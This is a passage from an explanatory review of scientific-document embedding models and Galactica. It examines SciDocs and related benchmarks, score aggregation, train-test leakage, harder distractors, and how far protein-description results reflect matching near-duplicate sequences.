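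SciBERT was therefore a weak baseline for ranking, and SIF is a more useful comparison. SIF averages 75.9, 16.3 points above SciBERT and 4.1 below SPECTER, even though it cannot distinguish "the drug beat the placebo" from "the placebo beat the drug". A method can get most of the score just from which words a paper uses.

The random candidates help to explain why. If only 5 of the 30 papers share the query's subject, a model can do well by recognising the subject, without judging which of several similar papers is closest. Embedding models agree much less about which papers are closest. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compared ten models, including SciBERT and SPECTER, on 500,000 papers. The models arranged the disciplines in similar ways, but any two models shared, on average, only 8 of the 25 nearest neighbours they found for a paper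 within its own discipline and period.

### Recommendations and the live test

On the recommendation task, nDCG scores range from 51.3 for random vectors to 53.9 for SPECTER, a difference of only 2.6 points. Cohan and colleagues explain that the network's other features limit how much the embeddings can affect the score.

The recommendation task is also too noisy to rank good embeddings. Ostendorff and colleagues retrained SPECTER on a different sample of papers, which left out those in SciDocs because 40.5% of those papers had been in the original training data. Its average fell only from 80.0 to 79.4, but its recommendation nDCG fell to 52.2, while the released version scores 54.6. The scores of the three versions of SPECTER cover nearly as wide a range as the gap between random vectors and SPECTER in the original table. They also trained a model on the answers to the SciDocs tests, including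 the recommendation clicks, and it scored 53.8, below the released version.

Cohan and colleagues also tested recommendations on real users, showing some of them suggestions from a SPECTER-based recommender and others suggestions from the search engine's existing one, which ranked papers by text similarity. Visits led to a click 46.5% more often with SPECTER, in a test with 4,113 clicks. If the two recommenders appeared equally often, SPECTER's suggestions would have received about 2,445 of those clicks and the other's about 1,668, a gap far too large to be chance.

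This is the most practical evidence for SPECTER because it shows that people found the suggestions more worth opening. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the embeddings. The other nine features, such as shared references, may have contributed if the new recommender also used them, and the old recommender's text matching was a fairly weak baseline. A fairer test of the embeddings would have compared two recommenders that differed only in the embedding they used.

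### What an average of 80.0 means

SPECTER's headline result, an average of 80.0 against 76.9 for the next best method, is the plain mean of twelve scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that several well-known benchmarks still use the mean by default, despite criticism that it combines gains that may not be comparable.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, show the problem with an invented example. Three systems take six tests, where lower scores are better. Scores fall between 0 and 5 on five of the tests and between 10 and 15 on the sixth. System A has the best total because it does best on the sixth test. Ranking the systems on each test and adding up the ranks instead puts system C first and A last.

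All the SciDocs scores run from 0 to 100, but the same score means different things on different tasks. Random vectors score 4.8 on the field task. On the ranking tasks they score about 25 in MAP and about 52 in nDCG, as expected when 5 related papers are scattered at random among 30. A score of 52 is therefore chance level in nDCG on direct citation but well above chance in F1 on the field task. The size of a lead also depends on the ranking measure. For the same lists of papers on direct citation, SPECTER leads SciBERT by 40.0 points in MAP and by 23.2 in nDCG.

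The highest achievable score is uncertain too. Ostendorff and colleagues trained a model on the test answers, and it averaged only 83.0, which they treat as an estimate of the most that this kind of training can achieve. SPECTER is 3 points below that estimate and 20 below a perfect score. The estimate is rough, since a few models beat it on individual tasks.

The mean also gives some tasks more weight than others. Each ranking task contributes two of the twelve scores, so the four together make up two-thirds of the average. They account for 95% of SPECTER's lead over SciBERT:

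- four ranking tasks: 233.2 of the 245.1 points in total
- two classification tasks: 8.0 points
- recommendation: 3.9 points

Recommendation has almost no influence on the average. Replacing random vectors with SPECTER's raises the two recommendation scores by 2.6 and 3.2 points, which adds about half a point to the average. Singh adds that models' scores on the SciDocs tasks are highly correlated, so the four ranking tasks are more like one test counted several times than four separate tests.

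SPECTER leads on ten of the twelve scores, so it would come first under almost any method of combining them. The order behind it depends more on the method. SGC is second by the mean, narrowly ahead of Citeomatic and SIF, because of its large lead on direct citation. But if these three are ranked on each score and the ranks are added up, Citeomatic comes first with 22, and SGC and SIF tie on 25.

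### Which parts of the method mattered

Cohan and colleagues also changed one part of SPECTER at a time and recorded the average on SciDocs:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full model | 80.0 |
| With the journal or conference name added | 79.9 |
| Without hard negatives | 78.4 |
| Starting from BERT-Large instead of SciBERT | 77.5 |
| Without the abstract | 68.1 |
| With author names added | 67.3 |

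Adding authors' names to SPECTER's input hurt performance more than removing the abstract. With the names added, the average score fell from 91.5 to 71.0 on the citation tasks, but only from 84.2 to 82.7 on the classification tasks. Cohan and colleagues suggest that most names are too rare for the model to learn from. SciBERT's vocabulary also splits many names into fragments, so papers by unrelated authors can look alike because their names share a fragment.

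They also trained SciBERT directly on triplets built from co-views, co-reads or co-citations, the signals that three of the ranking tasks test. The models trained on one signal averaged between 76.0 and 77.1, and one trained on all three averaged 78.0, 2 points below SPECTER. Citations seem to be a better source of training examples than the users' own behaviour. However, the co-read data covered only 14,000 query papers and the co-view data 65,000, compared with SPECTER's 146,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap.

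Later work makes it less certain that a model needs scientific pretraining, even though SPECTER lost 2.5 points with BERT-Large, the bigger network. Ostendorff and colleagues kept SPECTER's loss function and number of triplets but chose the papers differently. They mapped the whole citation network, then took positives from a query paper's close neighbourhood and hard negatives from further out. Their model, SciNCL, averaged 81.8 when it started from SciBERT and 81.4 when it started from BERT-Large. With only 1% of the triplets, about 6,800, it still averaged 80.8.

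## Does a high SciDocs score show that a model understands papers?

A high SciDocs score shows that a model can tell what a paper is about well enough to find others like it, but understanding a paper also means knowing what it found. If someone swapped the 45 and the 25 in the tabrolol abstract, the drug would look worse than the placebo, but the paper would still belong with the same beta blocker trials. A model whose embedding ignored the change would score just as well on SciDocs.

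A higher SciDocs score doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands papers better. Ostendorff and colleagues found that ordinary BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, averaged 63.4, while SciBERT, which was trained on a million papers, averaged 59.6. SciBERT was better at sorting papers by disease (80.7 to 74.3), but the ranking tasks dominate the average. The distances between BERT's representations of papers happened to suit those tasks, even though BERT wasn't trained to produce useful distances.

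### Citations in both the training and the test

SPECTER learned from citations, and four of the twelve SciDocs scores measure how well a model recovers citations or co-citations. High scores on those four may show only that the training worked.

The other eight scores use different signals. Co-views and co-reads record what people opened on a search engine. The disease labels come from Medical Subject Headings, a standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers, and the field labels come from a Microsoft database. SPECTER scored best on all eight, and users of the live recommender clicked more often when SPECTER helped choose the papers. SPECTER evidently learned something from citations that is useful for other tasks.

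The four SciDocs ranking tasks are less independent than they look. *SciRepEval* (Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2022) reports correlations above 0.99 between models' scores on these tasks, so a model's citation score predicts its co-view score almost perfectly. Part of the reason may be that readers often move from a paper to one it cites.

Singh and colleagues also found that about 1,700 papers in the direct citation task are wrongly labelled as cited by the query paper, when they are really citations of citations. That is about a third of the task's cited papers, of which there are at most 5,000. SPECTER's training used citations of citations as hard negatives, yet the model still scored 88.3, probably because even a mislabelled paper is much closer to the query's subject than 25 random papers are.

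### Harder distractors

Medić and Šnajder (2022), in *Large-scale Evaluation of Transformer-based Article Encoders on the Task of Citation Recommendation*, replaced the 25 random papers with collections of 200,000 to 2 million candidates. They tested each method on 3,800 papers published in 2019, each citing about 29 papers that the method had to find among the candidates.

Their baseline was BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a candidate by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more. If n of N papers contain a word, its weight is

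ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

In a collection of a million papers, BM25 gives a word that occurs in 100 of them a weight of 9.2 and a word that occurs in half of them a weight of 0.7. It also limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and it adjusts for the length of the text. It is not trained on citations and does not match synonyms.

| Method | MAP, 200,000 candidates | MAP, 2 million candidates |
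|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.4 | 22.5 |
| SciBERT | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| SPECTER | 37.4 | 19.2 |
| SciNCL | 42.5 | 21.6 |

SPECTER's drop from 88.3 on SciDocs proves little by itself, because any method scores lower when it has to search 2 million papers instead of 30. The comparison with BM25, which matches words, is more informative. SPECTER scored lower than BM25 at every collection size, and SciNCL's lead over BM25 disappeared as the collection grew.

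SPECTER's results also varied by field. When Medić and Šnajder gave each of 19 fields its own collection of up to 100,000 papers, SPECTER scored higher than BM25 in medicine (48.6 to 46.3) but much lower in history (17.4 to 32.8). Singh and colleagues counted nearly 200,000 computer science papers and 75,000 medical papers in SPECTER's training data, but only 159 history papers.

Searching millions of papers is expensive, so Medić and Šnajder also built a small benchmark, the Multi-Domain Citation Recommendation dataset (MDCR). Each of its 3,800 queries comes with five papers that the query cites and 60 that it doesn't. The 60 consist of ten from each of six sources, which Medić and Šnajder also tested separately:

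| Source of the distractors | BM25 | SciBERT | SPECTER | SciNCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers | 93.0 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Most cited papers in the field | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Papers that BM25 ranked highly | 52.2 | 50.5 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Papers that SPECTER ranked highly | 68.8 | 47.6 | 51.1 | 61.2 |
| Papers that SciNCL ranked highly | 68.0 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 54.1 |
| Neighbours in the citation network | 58.0 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
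| **All 60 together** | **33.7** | **20.9** | **30.6** | **32.6** |

With five cited papers among 15, a random order would score about 44 in MAP. SPECTER is nearly perfect at ranking cited papers above random ones, but it scores only 13 points above chance when the uncited papers come from the same part of the citation network. For the tabrolol trial, such a paper might be another study that cites the earlier beta blocker trial. BM25, SPECTER and SciNCL score within a point of each other on this row, so training on citations gave no real advantage when the cited and uncited papers were closely related.

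MDCR puts these methods at a disadvantage in two ways. First, it deliberately includes papers that BM25, SPECTER and SciNCL had ranked too high, which lowers their scores relative to any other model. Second, it counts every uncited paper as a wrong answer. McNamara and Ramlan (2025), in *Citation Recommendation Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*, note that reference lists reflect their authors' biases, so a system gets no credit for suggesting an equally good paper that the authors left out. Some of the suggestions counted as SPECTER's errors are probably sensible.

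SPECTER2, the successor to SPECTER, scored 38.4 on MDCR, 4.7 points above BM25. Singh and colleagues warn that 23% of MDCR's papers, though not the citation links, were in SPECTER2's training data. MDCR also didn't include distractors chosen from SPECTER2's own mistakes, so its true lead over BM25 may be smaller.

### Test papers in the training data

Similarly, 126,176 (40.5%) of the 311,860 papers in SPECTER's training data appear in SciDocs. In their main text, Ostendorff and colleagues describe the 40.5% as a share of the SciDocs papers, but the counts in their appendix show that it is a share of the training papers.

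SPECTER was trained on these papers' titles, abstracts and citations, but not on their topic labels or the clicks in the recommendation task, so it couldn't have memorised the answers to those tasks. Memorisation is harder to rule out for the citation tasks, where the answers are the same kind of information as the training signal.

To check the effect, Ostendorff and colleagues trained SciNCL on two sets of 684,100 triplets. SciNCL uses citations alone to compute an embedding for each paper in the citation network. The 21st to 25th nearest papers to a query in this embedding space serve as positives, and the 3,999th and 4,000th nearest serve as hard negatives. The gap between these ranks keeps a paper from being both a positive and a negative for the same query.

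Ostendorff and colleagues built one training set to imitate SPECTER's, including its overlap with SciDocs. They found 96% of SPECTER's query papers in S2ORC, an open database of papers and citations, and replaced the rest with random papers from outside SciDocs. For the clean set, they identified 98.6% of the SciDocs papers and removed them before choosing any triplets. They then retrained SPECTER on random papers from the remaining collection.

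| Training data | SPECTER | SciNCL | SciNCL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With SciDocs papers | 80.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |
| Without SciDocs papers | 79.4 | 81.1 | 1.7 |

Removing the overlap between training and test data lowered SPECTER's and SciNCL's average scores by less than a point each. On direct citation, SPECTER's MAP fell from 88.3 to 86.2 and SciNCL's from 93.6 to 91.4. Both models got slightly better at sorting papers by disease. Leakage can't explain SPECTER's 20-point lead over SciBERT, or SciNCL's lead over SPECTER.

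The 0.6-point drop does not measure exactly how much leakage raised SPECTER's score. The clean set contains 680,967 different papers, compared with 248,007 in the imitation of SPECTER's data, and the extra variety may have made up for some of the loss. Also, SPECTER's 80.0 is the score Cohan and colleagues published, while the 79.4 comes from a model Ostendorff and colleagues trained with their own program.

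### One embedding for every purpose

SciDocs uses the same embedding of a paper for every task. Singh and colleagues suspected that a single list of numbers could not serve all the purposes people have for it, and built SciRepEval to find out. The benchmark has 24 tasks in four formats:

- *Classification* means assigning a label, such as whether a paper is about biomimicry, the imitation of nature in engineering.
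- *Regression* means predicting a number, such as a paper's citation count or its average score from peer reviewers.
- *Proximity* means ranking papers by their closeness to another paper, for example to match a submission with suitable reviewers.
- *Search* means ranking papers by their closeness to a short typed query.

It includes all the SciDocs tasks except the noisy recommendation task.

Singh and colleagues built SPECTER2 in two stages. They first repeated SPECTER's citation training with about ten times as much data, from 23 fields. Then they trained the model on large datasets in all four formats, adding a small network for each format, called an adapter, that adjusts the embedding. Each adapter has about a million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the main model. The tabrolol abstract would therefore get different embeddings for search and classification.

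| Model | Overall average | Tasks used to train SPECTER2 | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTER2, one embedding per format | 70.9 | 62.4 | 73.9 |
| SPECTER2, one embedding for all formats | 69.0 | 60.2 | 72.1 |
| SPECTER2, citation training only | 69.1 | 56.3 | 73.6 |
| SciNCL | 68.8 | 55.6 | 73.4 |
| SPECTER | 67.5 | 54.7 | 72.0 |
| SciBERT | 58.0 | 51.5 | 60.2 |

Training one embedding on all the formats did not raise the average score, while using adapters to produce a separate embedding for each format raised it by 1.8 points. Nearly all of the improvement over citation training came from the tasks that supplied training data, although the test examples were new. The other tasks improved by only 0.3 points. Adapters seem to help a model do familiar tasks better, but there is little sign that they improve its general grasp of papers.

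Predicting peer review scores is the SciRepEval task that comes closest to judging a paper's quality. Singh and colleagues measured performance on it with Kendall's tau, which is 100 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. A version of SPECTER2 with a separate embedding for regression scored 22.2. Ignoring ties, it would put two papers in the right order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers often disagree, so no model could score 100, but 22.2 is weak evidence that the model can judge papers.

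### Newer models and finer distinctions

Researchers still use SPECTER2 widely. In 2025, McNamara and Ramlan used its embeddings to represent the text of papers in a citation recommender. *A Semantic Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) uses the embeddings to map papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research. The search system in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) uses them to find physics papers. A comparison with two newer general models, Qwen3 and Nomic, showed only small differences.

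On SciRepEval, too, newer and larger models are only slightly ahead. *SemCSE* (2025) reports an average of 66.2 for NvEmbed-V2 (7.9 billion parameters) and 65.5 for the citation-trained version of SPECTER2 (109 million). On the proximity tasks, SPECTER scored 80.1, SPECTER2 with its proximity adapter 81.4, NvEmbed-V2 81.2, and a general model with only 22 million parameters 80.7. Either these models are equally good at finding related papers, or the tasks are too easy to reveal a difference.

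A stricter test in *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) did find differences. Yoo linked 3.58 million papers by citations, shared references and co-citations. An algorithm divided this network into about 73,000 sub-fields, and then into about 329,000 research agendas, which are groups of papers on the same narrow question. For 1.6 million of the papers, Yoo measured how often a paper's ten nearest neighbours by embedding came from the same group.

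| Model | Same sub-field | Same research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | 52.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 51.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 47.3% | 17.8% |
| SPECTER2 | 44.7% | 15.2% |

All four models did far better than chance, but about eight in ten neighbours belonged to a different agenda. For one paper on the ultraviolet light of a type of young star, all ten neighbours were about the same type of star, but only one shared the paper's agenda. The others used X-rays, infrared light or other methods. SPECTER2 did worst in biomedicine, where only 8.1% of neighbours shared an agenda. Yoo attributes this to biomedical papers reusing words such as "inhibitor" and "receptor", which can make papers on different drugs look almost identical. A paper on tabrolol would probably have this problem.

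Yoo used SPECTER2 without its proximity adapter, which may have lowered its score slightly. The adapter adds only 0.4 points on MDCR and 0.3 on the proximity tasks in *SemCSE*, so it probably wouldn't close the gap. The groups are also only approximate. An algorithm set their boundaries, and a nearby paper in another group may still be worth reading.

### Finding papers and reading them

Even if a model lists related papers perfectly, someone still has to read them. For example, two beta blocker trials might both report how many patients reached "normal" blood pressure but define normal differently. A good embedding should place the trials close together, but anyone combining their results should first notice the different definitions. SPECTER can't point out this difference because it outputs 768 numbers for each paper, not answers.

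*SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests generators on this kind of reading. Experts wrote 124 questions about 116 papers in five scientific domains. Some questions ask for the evidence behind a claim or for errors in a table, and others require a model to combine notation, datasets or results from several papers. Each question comes in English and Chinese, with the papers either as page images or as extracted text with the figures in place, for a total of 496 test items. Fixed rules score 57 of the questions, another language model scores 66, and a program runs the answer to the last one. In a check of 100 answers, a human expert agreed with the scoring model 92% of the time.

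Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score in September 2026, at 62.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.0 and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 59.9. The lowest of the 13 models scored 40.2. Qwen3.8-Max scored best on questions that span several papers, at 63.0.

The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues removed every question that four strong models had all answered correctly, so the best model's score of 62.6 doesn't mean that it fails at a third of ordinary reading. Two of those four, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.5, were also among the 13 models in the final comparison, so the screening may have lowered their scores more than the other models'.

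Presentation also affects scores. A model's best and worst variants differed by an average of 6.6 points, even though the papers' content and the correct answers stayed the same. Kimi K2.5 scored 9 points higher with page images than with extracted text.

Claude Opus 5 made mistakes that a careful human reader might also make. It misread a graph with a logarithmic scale, giving the lower end of a range as 0.005 instead of 0.0008. When asked to check a table, it found two errors that the question's author had planted but missed a third, an incorrect mean. SciDocs could not detect mistakes like these, because none of them changes which papers are related.

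## What did Galactica learn from its corpus?

Unlike SPECTER, Galactica answers questions in words, so researchers can test how much science it learned in training as well as how it handles the text in a prompt. Taylor and colleagues wanted it to learn a great deal, arguing that a language model could store knowledge itself, whereas search engines only point to knowledge that people have already organised.

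### The corpus and the training

They trained five versions, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. The smallest is about the size of SciBERT, and they chose the largest so that it would run on a single server. All five learned from the same 106 billion tokens, about 33 times as many as SciBERT's:

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and abstracts | 88 billion | 83.0% |
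| Computer code | 7 billion | 6.9% |
| Reference works, such as Wikipedia and textbooks | 7 billion | 6.5% |
| Databases, mostly of molecules and proteins | 2 billion | 2.0% |
| Filtered web pages | 1 billion | 1.0% |
| Questions and tasks with their answers | 0.4 billion | 0.3% |
| Other | 0.2 billion | 0.2% |

The corpus covers 48 million papers, but it includes only the abstracts of about 40 million, because their full text was not open access. The other 8 million supply about nine-tenths of the tokens from papers. From one large set of full papers, Taylor and colleagues left out fields such as economics, psychology and history, and journals whose papers averaged less than one citation.

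Galactica's training covered 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes through the corpus. Earlier research had suggested that repetition harms a model because it can cause overfitting, in which the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. But at all five model sizes, the error on held-out text kept falling through four passes. The largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth pass, and the team stopped there. They suspect that models benefit from repeated passes over carefully chosen text, or over scientific text in particular, but they did not test which.

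Galactica reads each character of a molecule or protein as a separate token, because an ordinary vocabulary would cut these strings into arbitrary chunks. Molecules are written in SMILES, a notation that represents each one as a line of characters. The amino acid glycine, for example, is C(C(=O)O)N. Proteins are chains of amino acids, written with one letter for each of the 20 common kinds. Special tokens mark where a molecule or protein begins and ends, and others mark citations and step-by-step working.

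The sequences appear in documents that describe them. The entry for a type of collagen, for example, contains the protein's sequence, its name, its gene, the species and a paragraph on its role in cartilage. The sequence comes first in about half of the protein entries and last in the rest, so that the model learns to predict descriptions from sequences and vice versa. To keep sequences from crowding out prose, the team included only 2 million of the 110 million molecules in one database and about 0.5 million of the 227 million proteins in another.

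### Questions in the training text

Questions and tasks made up 0.3% of the corpus, but they matter more than that share suggests. Developers often pretrain a model on general text and then fine-tune it on many tasks written as instructions. Galactica's developers instead mixed the tasks into the pretraining text, a method they called *prompt pre-training*. They wrote out each example from the training sets of existing benchmarks with its answer. The tabrolol abstract would appear with the question "Does tabrolol control blood pressure in adults with type 2 diabetes?" and the answer "yes".

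Smaller models fine-tuned on questions had beaten much larger models on some exams. Galactica's developers took this to suggest that the small models already had the necessary knowledge but lacked practice with the format. Adding practice questions took fewer resources than adding parameters or a trillion more tokens.

Galactica's pretraining text included about 1.3 million prompts. Roughly 783,000 were about the properties of chemicals, 257,000 were multiple-choice questions and 156,000 were exercises in picking out names in a text. An appendix lists more than 2 million chemistry prompts, so the 783,000 figure is uncertain. The largest set of exam questions, with 180,894 prompts, came from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions, while PubMedQA supplied only 495. Some of the naming exercises came from JNLPBA, BC5CDR and ChemProt, three of the datasets used to test SciBERT.

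Taylor and colleagues call a benchmark *in-domain* if its training set was in this mixture and *out-of-domain* otherwise. MedMCQA and PubMedQA are in-domain. The prompts included no test questions from either, so the in-domain scores are legitimate, but comparisons with other models are uneven. On MedMCQA, the other models were given five worked examples. Galactica was tested zero-shot, but it had been trained on 180,894 worked examples, about four times each.

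According to *CHEMSETS*, a 2025 benchmark for chemistry models, developers typically test a new model only on tasks it was trained for and compare it with models trained on other tasks.

An out-of-domain task could still be familiar to Galactica, because the label records only whether one particular training set was included, not whether similar ones were. MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, is labelled out-of-domain, but its questions are multiple-choice and medical, like those in MedMCQA.

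Galactica's lead on a benchmark could therefore come from its scientific corpus, from the prompts included in its pre-training, or from both. The paper lists among its limitations that the team did not "specifically disentangle" the two effects or compare prompt pre-training with the usual fine-tuning on instructions. The team could have separated the effects by training two smaller models on the same corpus, one with the prompts and one without. This would have been feasible, since the team did train a pair of 6.7-billion-parameter models to compare two ways of writing citations.

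### Recalling equations and reactions

The team's tests of recall depend less on practice questions. In one, the team gave Galactica the names of 434 well-known equations, with prompts such as "The formula for Bessel's differential equation is:", and checked its answers by hand because many equations have several correct forms. Other tests asked for the products of a chemical reaction, the constellation that contains a galaxy cluster, the group a mineral belongs to, or properties of the 20 common amino acids. BioLAMA, an existing test, asks for biomedical facts. All the questions were zero-shot.

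The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Galactica, GPT-3 and two open general models, BLOOM and OPT, which have about 175 billion parameters each.

| Model | Equations | Reactions | Minerals | Galaxy clusters | Amino acids | BioLAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 120 billion | 68.2 | 43.1 | 29.4 | 24.2 | 21.0 | 8.0 |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 51.5 | 36.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
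| GPT-3 | 49.0 | 35.1 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| BLOOM | 21.4 | 22.4 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| OPT | 8.9 | 12.7 | 1.6 | 21.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 |

The largest Galactica got about 296 of the equations right, and GPT-3 about 213. Even the version with 30 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as BLOOM or OPT, got more than twice as many equations right as either. Models evidently learn equations efficiently from scientific text. The largest Galactica scored 83.5% in mathematics but 36.4% in economics, one of the fields that the team had filtered out of part of the corpus.

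BioLAMA is the exception. Galactica scored below GPT-3 and BLOOM on it, even though Galactica's training text included 21 million abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompts confuses every model. The scores fit this explanation, since the 120-billion-parameter version scored 8.0 and the 1.3-billion-parameter version 7.2. Because a 90-fold increase in size made so little difference, BioLAMA is a weak measure of which model learned more biomedicine.

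The other scores probably overstate Galactica's advantage over GPT-3 somewhat. The team used these tests during development to find gaps in Galactica's knowledge and decide what to add to the corpus, an opportunity GPT-3's developers did not have. Galactica may really know more as a result, but part of its lead probably comes from having its corpus adjusted to these particular tests.

The tests mostly measure recall, though the reaction test is a partial exception. Given table salt and sulphuric acid, Galactica correctly predicted sodium hydrogen sulphate and hydrogen chloride. A chemist could work this out from general rules about how acids react with salts, or remember it from a textbook. The score doesn't distinguish reasoning from recall, and the reaction is common enough to appear many times in Galactica's corpus of 106 billion tokens.

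### Near duplicates in the test set

To find out whether a model has learned a rule, researchers usually test it on examples that were not in its training data. The standard method is a *random split*, which sets aside a random portion of the data for testing. This works well if the examples are unrelated, but related species have nearly identical versions of many proteins because they share ancestors. If the human version of a protein is in the training set and the chimpanzee version is in the test set, a model can get the answer right by matching the two.

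*Evaluating Sequence Foundation Models for Insect Olfactory Gene Discovery* describes the same problem for the genes that insects use to smell. A random split of these gene families tests whether a model can fill in gaps between near duplicates, but the purpose is to find genes in a new species. *How to approach machine learning-based prediction of drug/compound–target interactions* reports a similar problem in drug data, where at least 95% of the test proteins and 60% of the test compounds in its random splits resembled something in the training set.

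One way to measure the problem is to find the closest training item for each test item and average the similarities:

leakage = (1/n) × Σ max sim(test item, training item)

Here n is the number of test items, and "max" is the highest similarity between a given test item and any training item. If a test set had two proteins whose closest training relatives were 90% and 40% similar, the leakage would be 0.65.

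Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, consider this measure incomplete because it counts only the closest relative. They instead add up the similarities between all pairs of items on different sides of the split. Their program clusters similar items, then assigns whole clusters to training or testing so that this total is as small as possible. They compared these splits with random ones on several collections of molecules, using five kinds of model. In general, the less similarity a split left between training and test items, the further the models' scores fell below their random-split scores.

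Scores can fall drastically. Joeres and colleagues cite work on programs that predict whether two proteins bind. Many did very well on random splits but close to chance on proteins with few relatives in the training data. In another case, programs that predict whether a mutation is harmful could score well by taking a majority vote of the known mutations in the same protein, without considering the mutation itself.

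A random split produces one score that mixes performance on familiar and unfamiliar items. Sorting the test items by their similarity to the training data separates the two. If the score stays about the same as the items become less familiar, the model has probably learned something general, whereas a sharp drop means it was mostly matching test items to similar training examples.

### Proteins with and without relatives

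Taylor and colleagues were aware of this problem and set aside four groups of proteins:

- 5,456 proteins picked at random, many of which probably have close relatives in the training data.
- 109 proteins from elephants, manatees and related animals. Galactica was trained on no proteins from these animals, but it was trained on the equivalent proteins of other mammals.
- 51 proteins from CASP14, a 2020 contest in predicting protein structure. The team removed from training every sequence at least 50% identical to any of them.
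- The 167 sequences that they removed, which they call CASP-similar.

"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" first measured how well the model predicted the next amino acid in a protein sequence. The measure, *perplexity*, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so guessing at random among 20 amino acids would give 20. As Galactica grew from 1.3 billion to 120 billion parameters, its perplexity on proteins from the elephant group fell from 12.5 to 3.1, but on the CASP14 proteins it fell only from 17.6 to 17.3. A model that had learned general rules about how proteins are built should have improved on both. The largest model's predictions for the CASP14 proteins got worse from the fourth pass through the corpus, while its predictions for text in general were still improving.

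In the next two tests, Galactica had to describe a protein from its sequence. The keyword test required it to list the protein's database keywords, such as "cell membrane", and was scored by F1. The description test required a sentence or more on what the protein does and was scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the answer shares, in the same order, with the database's description. ROUGE-L scores are shown here on a scale of 0 to 100.

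| Parameters | Keywords: random | Keywords: elephant group | Keywords: CASP-similar | Description: random | Description: elephant group | Description: CASP-similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 15.2 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.9 | 26.0 | 17.4 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 25.1 | 33.3 | 18.4 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| 30 billion | 40.8 | 42.6 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 13.7 |
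| 120 billion | 48.7 | 54.5 | 21.9 | 25.2 | 27.2 | 25.2 |

On keyword prediction, scores for the random and elephant groups kept rising with model size, while the score for the CASP-similar group levelled off at about 22. Testing only on a random split would have given a score of 48.7 and made progress look steady.

One example from the elephant group is the African elephant's version of a channel that moves chloride through cell membranes. Faults in the human version cause cystic fibrosis. The database lists 23 keywords for the elephant protein, including "chloride channel", "ATP-binding" and "endosome". The 30-billion-parameter version of Galactica produced all 23 and no others, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 100.

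The closest protein in the training data was the horse's version of the same channel, and the two sequences are 91.8% similar. Galactica could have got a perfect score by linking the elephant's sequence to the horse's and repeating what it had learned about the horse protein. At least one keyword, "Reference proteome", is hard to explain any other way, because it records the status of a species' protein set in the database, which can't be inferred from the protein's function.

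Taylor and colleagues hypothesize that Galactica learned an implicit measure of similarity between sequences and used it to choose keywords. They found no biological pattern in which parts of a sequence most influenced the model's answers.

The description scores look more encouraging, since the score for the CASP-similar group nearly doubled between the two largest models. This result calls for caution because the team chose the group for its similarity to the 51 contest proteins and did not check how similar its members were to the remaining training data. A CASP-similar protein could still have a close relative there, as long as that relative was less than 50% identical to every contest protein.

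Answers can also score well on ROUGE-L by repeating stock phrases. In an example from *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer is a twelve-word opening followed by "ABC transporter domains". An answer that names the right domains in different wording scores 0.27. An answer that copies the opening but names the wrong domains shares 12 of its 15 words with the reference, which works out at 0.8.

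### Copying from the nearest protein

If Galactica was matching sequences, a program that does only that should do at least as well. Wu and colleagues tested this. Their simplest method, which involved no training, used a standard search tool to find the training sequence most similar to each test protein and copied its description. On descriptions from Swiss-Prot, the database behind Galactica's protein entries, this method scored 80.6 in ROUGE-L, while a 1.3-billion-parameter Galactica fine-tuned on the same data scored 42.4. On average, the search tool also did better than every language model they tested in each of their three comparisons.

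The largest Galactica model might have closed some of this gap, since Galactica's scores rose with model size. Copying also worked less well for describing proteins when Wu and colleagues let the tool search all the training sets at once instead of only the one for that task. Its score fell from 76.0 to 25.4, partly because the nearest protein's entry often answered a different question.

Still, copying the label of the closest training protein works unusually well on the benchmarks in this area. For most of the tasks examined, that label was exactly right for more than half of the test proteins. *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering* (2026) reports a share of over 90% for Mol-Instructions, one of the most widely used collections.

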